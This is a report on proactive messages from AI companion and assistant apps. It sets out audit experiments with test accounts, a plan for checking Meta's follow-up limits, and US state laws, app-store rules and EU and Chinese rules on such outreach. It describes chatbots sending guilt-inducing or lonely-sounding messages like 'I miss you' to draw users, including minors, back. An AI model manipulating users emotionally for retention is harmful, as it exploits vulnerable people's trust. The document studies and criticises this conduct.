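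Adding accounts usually improves an estimate more than adding days. Watching 28 accounts for one day would show differences between users that watching one account for 28 days cannot, though it would miss any message that takes longer than a day to arrive. A study needs enough days to cover the longest silence the researchers want to test, and then as many accounts as they can run.

Accounts can also depend on each other. If the company sends everyone a greeting on Valentine's Day, a study with 30 accounts will record one decision 30 times. Starting the absences on different dates makes such campaigns easier to recognise, because the messages will arrive on the same date after absences of different lengths.

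### Separating usefulness from retention

A system built to be useful should write when it can help with something, while one built for retention should write when the user seems to be drifting away. Researchers can tell which rule a system follows by giving only some accounts a dated event and varying how long each account has been silent when the date arrives.

In this example, the researcher randomly assigns 30 accounts to six groups of five. In three groups, users tell the chatbot that they have a job interview on 20 March. In the other three, users have an equally long conversation about cooking. Within each set of three, one group stops using the app on 10 March, one on 15 March and one on 18 March.

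The table shows when each rule would produce a message, on the assumption that the retention rule writes after three days of silence.

| Last activity | Event | Usefulness rule | Retention rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Interview on 20 March | 19 or 20 March | 13 March |
| 15 March | Interview on 20 March | 19 or 20 March | 18 March |
| 18 March | Interview on 20 March | 19 or 20 March | 21 March |
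| 10 March | None | No message | 13 March |
| 15 March | None | No message | 18 March |
| 18 March | None | No message | 21 March |

The different stopping dates are essential. If every account stopped on 17 March, a message on 20 March would fit both rules.

Suppose 12 of the 15 accounts with an interview receive a message on 19 or 20 March, but only one of the other 15 does. If the interview made no difference, random assignment would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand studies. The result would therefore be strong evidence that the interview affects when the app sends messages.

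Real systems may not follow their rules exactly. Feng and colleagues found that the prompt for the companion Miru gives examples of how long a silence might last but sets no fixed thresholds for sending messages. Miru's messages could come after quite different lengths of silence, so researchers should compare groups of accounts and not expect every account to receive a message at the same hour.

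A message's timing and content can also suggest different triggers. If an account that stopped on 10 March receives "Good luck next week!" on 13 March, the message mentions the interview, but silence probably triggered it, and the system may then have searched its memory for a topic. The codebook records what the message mentions, so identifying the trigger requires comparing the groups.

An app designed to send useful messages might still send none near the interview if, like the assistant GAIA, it writes only about reminders and tracked tasks. An extra group of accounts could therefore ask for a reminder on the evening before the interview. If that reminder arrives and the other accounts receive nothing, the app can send a message on a chosen date but waits for a request.

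Researchers could first try the experiment on open-source systems whose rules they can read. GAIA should message only the accounts that asked for a reminder, while Miru and the component dylan-heartbeat should respond when an account goes silent. If the experiment failed to tell these systems apart, its results for a commercial app would mean little. The trial would also show how the programs behave in use.

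### What a log can and cannot prove about motive

Even a clear result from this experiment shows what triggers the messages, but not the company's goal in sending them. A company that cares only about retention might send more messages about job interviews because people open them. The log would then show well-timed, useful messages, even though the company would stop sending them if they no longer brought people back.

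Messages triggered by silence are also ambiguous. Some users want a companion to notice when they have been away. Miru's prompt gives a long absence emotional meaning and dylan-heartbeat's does not, but both systems could send the same greeting after three days of silence.

Evidence about motive has to come from inside the company. Several kinds would help:

- **The score the system maximises.** ByteDance's published formula for Douyin's notifications is an example.
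- **Instructions to staff and contractors.** The guidelines for Meta's Project Omni named re-engagement and retention as aims, alongside value for users.
- **Results of internal experiments.** These would show which outcomes the company measured and which it ignored.
- **Decisions to launch or withdraw a feature.** These show which outcome the company preferred when it could not have both.

The last kind is the most revealing. Suppose one version of a greeting brings back more users, while another leaves more of them glad, a month later, that they received it. If a company sees both results and chooses the first version, that choice shows its priority more clearly than a mission statement can. A decision like this about Pulse would reveal more about its purpose than OpenAI's slogan did.

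Reviewers can judge a message without knowing the designer's motive. Rauh and colleagues' definition of dark patterns, for example, applies whatever the designer intended. Reviewers can see from a log that an app sends guilt-inducing messages at night and makes them hard to stop, and this may be enough to ask the company to change the app.

### A test plan for Meta's limits

A company's stated limits are easier to test than its motives because coders can check them against the log. This plan covers the three limits that Meta described in July 2025: the 14-day window, the five-message minimum and the stop after one ignored follow-up. It also distinguishes between the versions of the window that different news outlets reported.

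The test needs adult accounts, because Meta excludes under-18s. It also needs existing characters, whose descriptions will stay the same during the study because Meta no longer allows editing. The model behind a character may still change, so all the groups should run at the same time.

Each of the 30 accounts writes to one character, following one of three schedules. Day 0 is the day of its first message.

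| Group | What ten accounts send | Follow-up allowed under Meta's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Four messages | Four questions on day 0 | None |
| Five messages | Five questions on day 0 | One, no later than day 14 |
| Late return | One question on day 0 and five on day 16 | None if the 14 days run from the first interaction, or one by day 30 if they move forward with the user's messages |

The scheduled messages are all questions, so that they also meet the minimum as heise online describes it. After sending them, researchers do not open the chat or answer a follow-up, because Meta might treat either as a response. They read the text of follow-ups in the notification log and continue recording until day 45.

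They also have to separate the characters from Meta's other senders. Meta (2026) describes tasks for its general assistant, such as a running plan that arrives every Monday or an alert about new sneakers. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes another agent that suggests ideas proactively. Instagram creators can also let an AI version of themselves answer direct messages and story replies. The July 2025 limits apply to follow-ups from AI Studio characters, so a Monday running plan would not break them. The test accounts should not create tasks, use Muse or reply to stories.

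| What the log shows | What follows |
|---|---|
| A character follows up with a four-message account | Contradicts the five-message minimum |
| A character sends a second follow-up after the first went unanswered | Contradicts the limit of one ignored follow-up |
| A five-message account receives a follow-up after day 14 | Contradicts every reported version of the 14-day limit |
| A late-return account receives a follow-up between day 17 and day 30 | Contradicts TechCentral.ie's version, which counts from the first interaction, but fits the versions in SiliconANGLE and The Decoder |
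| Five-message accounts receive one follow-up each by day 14, and four-message accounts receive none | Fits the limits |
| No account receives a follow-up | Leaves the limits untested, because Meta may have ended the feature |

One well-documented breach is enough to show that a limit isn't always followed, but compliance is harder to establish. If none of the ten four-message accounts receives a follow-up, the true share of such accounts that would receive one could still be as high as 26%. With 30 accounts, that figure falls to about 10%.

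Researchers should rule out simpler explanations before reporting a breach. A phone that was offline may receive an old notification on day 15, so the time shown in the chat matters more than the time of arrival. A character may also split one follow-up into two messages. The two-minute cut-off for split replies would also work here. A second message several days later would be a much clearer violation.

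Meta may have changed its limits since it described them in July 2025. A breach recorded now would show that the description no longer matches what its characters do, but not that it was false at the time. Researchers should therefore send Meta the log entries before publishing and ask which limits applied on those dates.

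## Which messages the law and app-store rules reach

Meta set its own limits on follow-up messages and can drop them at any time. From 1 January 2027, companies with users in Washington State will also face a legal limit. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) lists eight "manipulative engagement techniques" that operators of companion chatbots must take reasonable measures to prevent when the user is a minor. The first is "Reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship", which describes many of the messages companion apps send to people who have stopped chatting.

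### When Washington's ban applies

The law's definition of a companion chatbot covers any AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, even if the company never markets it as a friend. A general assistant that remembers its users may therefore qualify. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as productivity or customer service, unless they both sustain a relationship and tend to elicit emotional responses. It also exempts narrow school tools, some video-game characters and some smart speakers.

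The ban protects users the operator knows to be under 18, and all users of a chatbot directed to minors. A 15-year-old who registers as a 22-year-old on an app for adults is unprotected unless the company learns their real age. It is less clear whether the ban applies if the teenager mentions a school exam in a chat. Connecticut and Oregon avoid part of this problem by also covering operators with "reason to believe" that a user is a minor. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* (2026) suggests that this standard may require companies to consider such contextual signals.

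Washington's law requires an operator to take "reasonable measures", so a single message that gets past those measures isn't necessarily a violation. The law doesn't define the phrase. In August 2026, Colorado's attorney general proposed rules for similar wording in that state's law. According to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, the factors are whether effective safeguards were available and how well the company tested, monitored, corrected and documented its system. The rules would not bind Washington's courts, but judges there might find them useful.

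Companies can block relational messages to minors' accounts in code, so a company that only added a sentence to the model's prompt would find it harder to argue that it had acted reasonably.

The law also describes the banned techniques as ones that cause the chatbot "to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user". A court could read this as a description of every technique on the list, or as an extra condition that the state must prove in each case. The choice of reading matters little for a message like "I miss you", but it could decide a borderline case, such as a cheerful greeting from a film character.

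### Who can sue

Violating HB 2225 also violates Washington's Consumer Protection Act, which both the attorney general and private individuals can enforce. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns businesses that private lawsuits significantly increase their legal risk. In Washington, however, that risk is limited when the messages are free.

Under *RCW 19.86.090* (Washington State Legislature), individuals can sue only if the violation injured them in their "business or property". A court can then award up to three times their actual damages. In *Montes v. SPARC Group LLC*, the state's Supreme Court confirmed that only economic losses qualify, which excludes mental distress (Gordon McCloud, 2026). The plaintiff had paid $6 for leggings that the retailer advertised as reduced from $12.50, a price it had allegedly almost never charged. The court found no injury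 because she received the leggings she wanted at the price she agreed to pay.

A teenager who loses sleep worrying about a lonely companion chatbot therefore has no private claim under this act. Even a teenager who returns to the app and buys virtual gems might not have a claim if the gems work as advertised, although the ruling concerned ordinary goods and a court could treat virtual gems differently. The attorney general does not have to prove injury or causation, so effective enforcement will depend mainly on that office.

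### Five messages under the Washington law

The table shows how the ban applies to five invented messages. In each case, the chatbot meets the law's definition and the company knows the recipient's age.

| Message | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I miss you" to a 15-year-old | Almost certainly | It prompts a minor to return for companionship |
| "I miss you" to a 35-year-old | No, unless the chatbot is directed to minors | The ban otherwise protects only known minors |
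| "Your history essay is due tomorrow" to a 15-year-old | No | It helps with a task |
| A morning briefing with the weather and school timetable to a 15-year-old | No | It provides information, not companionship |
| "20% off my premium chats today!" from a character to a 15-year-old | Unclear | It could be an invitation to shop or to return to the character |

If an app sends "I miss you" to someone who has been away, and a tap opens the chat, the company has a weak argument that the message only states a feeling and doesn't ask the person to return. Another item on the list bans simulated loneliness, but only after a user indicates that they want to end a conversation, use the app less or delete their account. Three days of silence may not count, so the ban on return prompts is the safer basis for a case.

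The operator still has to tell adults, at the start of an interaction and every three hours while it continues, that the chatbot isn't human. It is unclear whether a notification starts an interaction or whether the operator can wait to disclose until the user opens the chat. In either case, the disclosure requirement doesn't prevent further unprompted greetings.

Small wording changes could bring the homework reminder or the briefing under the ban. A reminder that reads "Come and study with me, I hate being alone" offers companionship, and a briefing that ends "I'm here if you need someone to talk to" might too. A reminder that tells a minor to come back every day could also fall under the item on statements that suggest a need to return frequently.

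The discount offer is the hardest of the five to classify. The law separately bans asking for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship", which would cover "Subscribe or we can't keep talking". It would probably not cover a discount announced in the company's name. A character who offers the discount uses the relationship to sell something but doesn't make the purchase a condition of continuing the relationship. A court would have to decide whether that offer invites the user back for companionship.

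### The other state laws

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to Tobey and colleagues. All twelve require disclosure that the user is talking to an AI and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. They differ much more in how they treat outreach.

| State | In force | Rules that affect outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | January 2027 | Measures against prompting minors to return for emotional support or companionship |
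| Connecticut | January 2027 | Measures against similar prompts, if the technique is intended to extend interaction |
| Georgia | July 2027 | Measures against similar prompts, plus tools to limit notifications |
| California | Mostly July 2027 | Push notifications off by default for children |
| Oregon | January 2027 | Measures against guilt-inducing messages after a minor signals a wish to leave or cut down |
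| Colorado | 2027 | No points or rewards that encourage minors' engagement |
| Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska | 2027 | General measures against emotional manipulation or excessive engagement of minors |
| Hawaii | Already in force | General measures of the same kind |
| New York | Already in force | Disclosure, with no extra duties for minors |
| Rhode Island | 2027 | Disclosure, with no extra duties for minors |

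The entries for Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Rhode Island follow Tobey and colleagues' overview, which groups the protections for minors together, so a company operating in those states should check each statute before relying on the comparison.

#### Connecticut and Georgia

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) lists nearly the same techniques as Washington's law, but it also requires the state to show that the company meant the technique to extend interaction. A log of messages is weak evidence of that intent, for the reasons in the previous section, so internal documents like the Project Omni guidelines would matter more.

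Connecticut also requires measures against "optimizing user engagement in any manner that disregards" the other protections. This could apply to an algorithm that learns which notifications make minors open the app. If the algorithm sent needy greetings because they worked best, the company could not defend itself just by saying that no employee had written a rule to send them.

The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* (2026) is the most explicit about notifications. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating distress, guilt, abandonment or loneliness when a minor tries to disable notifications. A companion that responded with "So you don't want to hear from me anymore?" would be a clear case of what those measures must prevent. Operators also have to offer minors or their parents reasonable tools to limit notifications.

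Georgia's attorney general can seek up to $10,000 per knowing violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for each affected user. If a company knowingly sent banned messages to 50 minors on each of seven days, the maximum would be 50 × 7 × $10,000 = $3.5 million. For some first violations, the attorney general may instead give the company 30 days to correct the problem.

The Connecticut and Georgia laws focus on what the chatbot does, while Washington's requires operators to prohibit "the use" of manipulative techniques. Washington's wording may therefore cover a marketing department's stock message, such as "We miss you!", more easily. In Connecticut and Georgia, a company could argue that the chatbot didn't send the message, though that argument would be weaker if the notification showed the character's name and portrait.

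#### California's default setting

California's first companion chatbot law, *SB 243*, mostly required disclosure. For known minors, it also required a break reminder at least every three hours during a continuing interaction. That requirement did not apply to messages sent while the user was away.

California changed its approach on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). This background suggests that legislators were thinking of general assistants as well as apps sold as friends.

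National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) explains that operators will have to disable push notifications by default on children's accounts, and that only a parent or guardian with a linked account can change the setting. The rule applies to push notifications whatever their purpose, so it would stop homework reminders and morning briefings as well as messages like "I miss you". It would not stop a greeting that waits in the chat. California separately requires operators to take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently, which could cover such a greeting.

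The office of Senator Padilla, the bill's author, describes the default as "no notifications". That is broader than "push notifications" in the technical sense, because an app can schedule a notification on the phone without receiving a push. A developer could try to exploit this difference, but the notification would look the same to a child and defeat the rule's purpose.

The law may affect some adults too. Operators must determine users' ages by specified methods or give everyone the protections meant for children. An operator that protects everyone can't change a user's default settings unless it actually knows that the user isn't a child. An adult could therefore stop receiving a companion's notifications until they proved their age.

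California also gives children a clearer route to court than Washington does. Mondaq's *California Opens the Courthouse Door* (2026) notes that a child can sue if certain violations cause serious emotional distress or a financial loss above $1,000. Violations of the default-setting rule are among those that can support a lawsuit. The law doesn't define serious emotional distress, but one unwanted greeting probably wouldn't qualify.

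#### Oregon and Colorado

Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires measures against unsolicited messages that simulate loneliness or distress after a minor indicates they want to end a conversation, spend less time with the chatbot or delete their account. The message doesn't have to arrive in the same conversation. If a teenager says "I'm going to use this less" and receives "I'm so lonely without you" the next evening, the law could cover that notification, provided it responds to what the teenager said.

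Oregon also requires measures against statements that would lead a minor to believe they are interacting with a person, and gives simulated emotional dependence as an example. A message such as "I can't cope without you" could therefore be covered even if the teenager never mentioned leaving. A daily compliment may fall under a separate provision on rewards or affirmations designed to maximise use.

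An injured user in Oregon can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Morgan Lewis points out that the law doesn't define a violation. If each message counts as a separate violation, a company could owe one user $20,000 for 20 notifications.

Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor signs new regulations on AI chatbots for minors* (2026) describes a ban on giving minors points or rewards that encourage engagement. Linky and Paradot offered virtual money to users who enabled notifications, and making the same offer to a minor in Colorado could violate the ban once it takes effect.

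Colorado also requires measures against "a response" that simulates emotional dependence, according to Tobey and colleagues. A company might argue that an unprompted message isn't a response. A state that wants to cover such messages could write "message" or "output" instead.

### Unprompted questions as part of the definition

Oregon and Georgia define the systems their laws cover partly by behaviour that resembles outreach. A chatbot counts as a companion only if it retains information about the user, sustains a dialogue about personal matters and asks unprompted questions about emotions. New York's earlier law uses the same three-part test but places no specific limit on unprompted emotional questions.

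The questions do not have to arrive as notifications. A chatbot that asks "Are you still sad about your grandmother?" during a chat about cooking could meet this part of the test. An app might try to avoid the law altogether by sending only statements, because the law covers only apps that meet all three parts.

Jon Pincus, who runs a privacy newsletter, raised this problem when Washington's bill contained a similar definition. In *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, he gives the example of a chatbot that says it has a question but isn't sure the user wants to hear it. If the user replies "Oh, please do ask", the question that follows is arguably no longer unprompted. The enacted Washington law omits this part of the definition, so a company there gains nothing by rewriting its greetings as statements.

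### A model ban on "companionship nudging"

The *Model State Law*, drafted by the consumer group Public Citizen, defines "companionship nudging" as reminding, prompting or nudging a user to return for emotional support or companionship. It prohibits companies from making this feature available to minors and requires reasonable age verification.

The wording resembles Washington's, but the ban would be stricter. It would apply to any generative AI chatbot that simulates conversation, whether or not it can sustain a relationship, and taking "reasonable measures" would not be enough to comply with the central ban. A minor could also recover $100 to $750 per incident, or actual damages if higher, without proving the economic loss that Washington requires.

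Public Citizen advises lawmakers to give companies time to phase out existing use, because abrupt changes to chatbots have triggered mental health crises in dependent users. A company could send fewer unprompted greetings over several weeks and explain the change in its own name. It should not have the companion tell users that the law is forcing them apart, because that could cause the distress the transition is meant to prevent.

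### Objections to the bans

Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) argues that parts of HB 2225 are too vague to follow. Its examples include "suggestive dialogue" and "excessive praise", which depend on tone, context and intent. The think tank, which generally favours limited regulation, wants requirements that apply to concrete product features and that outsiders can test.

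This criticism applies more strongly to praise than to outreach. A company can count the unprompted messages it sends to minors, and two coders can check whether they agree on which ones offer companionship. People will still dispute cases such as the character's discount, but a company can avoid most of these disputes by sending minors only messages that have a task-related reason. California's default is even easier to test, but that is because it treats useful reminders the same as greetings that plead for attention.

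Reason Foundation also proposed a defence for companies that disclose that the chatbot is an AI, keep it from claiming to be human and follow a crisis protocol. But its suggested amendment excludes violations of the section on manipulative techniques, so even if the legislature had adopted it, the defence would not have protected a company that prompted minors to return.

Its concern about age is harder to answer. A company that has to treat known minors differently may collect more personal information to identify them, or restrict everyone. For outreach, a less intrusive option is to leave relational messages off for anyone whose age the company doesn't know. Adults would then have to confirm their age to receive greetings, but nobody would need to do so just to chat.

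Pincus argues that the Washington ban is too narrow because it leaves out adults, including people with cognitive disabilities or mental health problems. The interviews with companion users partly support him, but some adults had set up the greetings themselves, which counts against a complete ban. A narrower rule could allow relational outreach to adults only if they request it, let them turn it off in the settings, and ban messages that express hurt or loneliness when they turn it off.

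The bans may also stop messages that would help a young person. For example, a companion chatbot might ask a 16-year-old "How did the exam go?" on the evening of an exam they had dreaded. The question is about a real event, but it also invites the teenager to come back and talk about their feelings. It is unclear under Washington's law whether that counts as a prompt to return for emotional support, so a cautious company would probably not send the message.

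How much this matters is uncertain, because no study described earlier isolates the benefit of a companion writing first. Legislators can still protect the most clearly useful messages. Connecticut exempts systems used solely for functions such as medication reminders, if they don't present themselves as human, use human-like features or aim to meet social or emotional needs. A company could also send a crisis line's number the day after a teenager mentions self-harm. Unlike "Come back and talk to me," that message directs the teenager to people who can help rather than to the chatbot.

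### App stores, the European Union and China

App-store rules cover promotional messages more clearly than emotional ones. Apple's App Review Guidelines allow promotional push notifications only if users have explicitly opted in through wording shown in the app, and the app must also let them opt out. Tapping "Allow" on the iPhone's general notification prompt is not enough. The rule would apply to the character's discount offer whatever the user's age. It is less clear whether "I miss you" counts as a promotion, even if the company sends it to bring a customer back.

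Google's permission rules for Android apply regardless of a notification's content. Georgia's new law doesn't make app stores liable merely for providing access to a chatbot that they neither operate nor control.

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI practices since February 2025, including the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age or disability. The ban applies only if the practice materially distorts a person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A single greeting would hardly meet that test, but a long series of notifications that drove a dependent teenager to spend heavily might. The European Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act could cover less severe cases, since it is meant to address dark patterns and addictive design.

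In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services. The draft required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and barred emotional companion services from obstructing users who wanted to leave. Both provisions concern conversations already under way. A broader provision against emotional manipulation could reach a notification that sounds needy, although the final wording may differ.

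### What an enforcer would need from a log

An investigator can use a notification log to show what a company sent, but needs separate evidence for each legal condition. For Washington's ban, the investigator could gather the following:

| What the state has to show | Evidence from the account and log | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The system is a companion chatbot | Chats in which it remembers the user across sessions | Product descriptions and design documents |
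| The company knew the user was a minor, or directed the chatbot to minors | The birth date entered at sign-up and any age check | Internal age estimates and advertising plans |
| The message prompted a return for companionship | Full text, sender, time since last use and the screen that opens after a tap | The instruction or template that produced it |
| The company lacked reasonable measures | Similar messages to many minors, or more after a complaint | Tests, safeguards and records of corrections |

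A test account helps with most of the middle column, but a researcher who registers as a 15-year-old is not a minor, so a message to that account may not itself violate the law. The message does show how the company treats an account with a child's birth date. To prove a violation, investigators would need messages that real minors received, or company records showing that the same system contacted minors.

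Test accounts would be more informative if they compared ages. An investigator could register 20 accounts to 15-year-olds and 20 to 25-year-olds, with otherwise identical histories. If 14 accounts in each group received an "I miss you" message, the company would appear to have no effective age-based safeguard. If 14 adult accounts and only one minor's account received it, the company probably has a safeguard that sometimes fails, and the case would depend on whether the company had noticed the failure and tried to fix it.

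Checking California's default requires less interpretation. The investigator would record the settings of a child's new account, confirm that no parent had changed them, and wait. Any push notification from the companion, regardless of its content, would be direct evidence that the default was not working.
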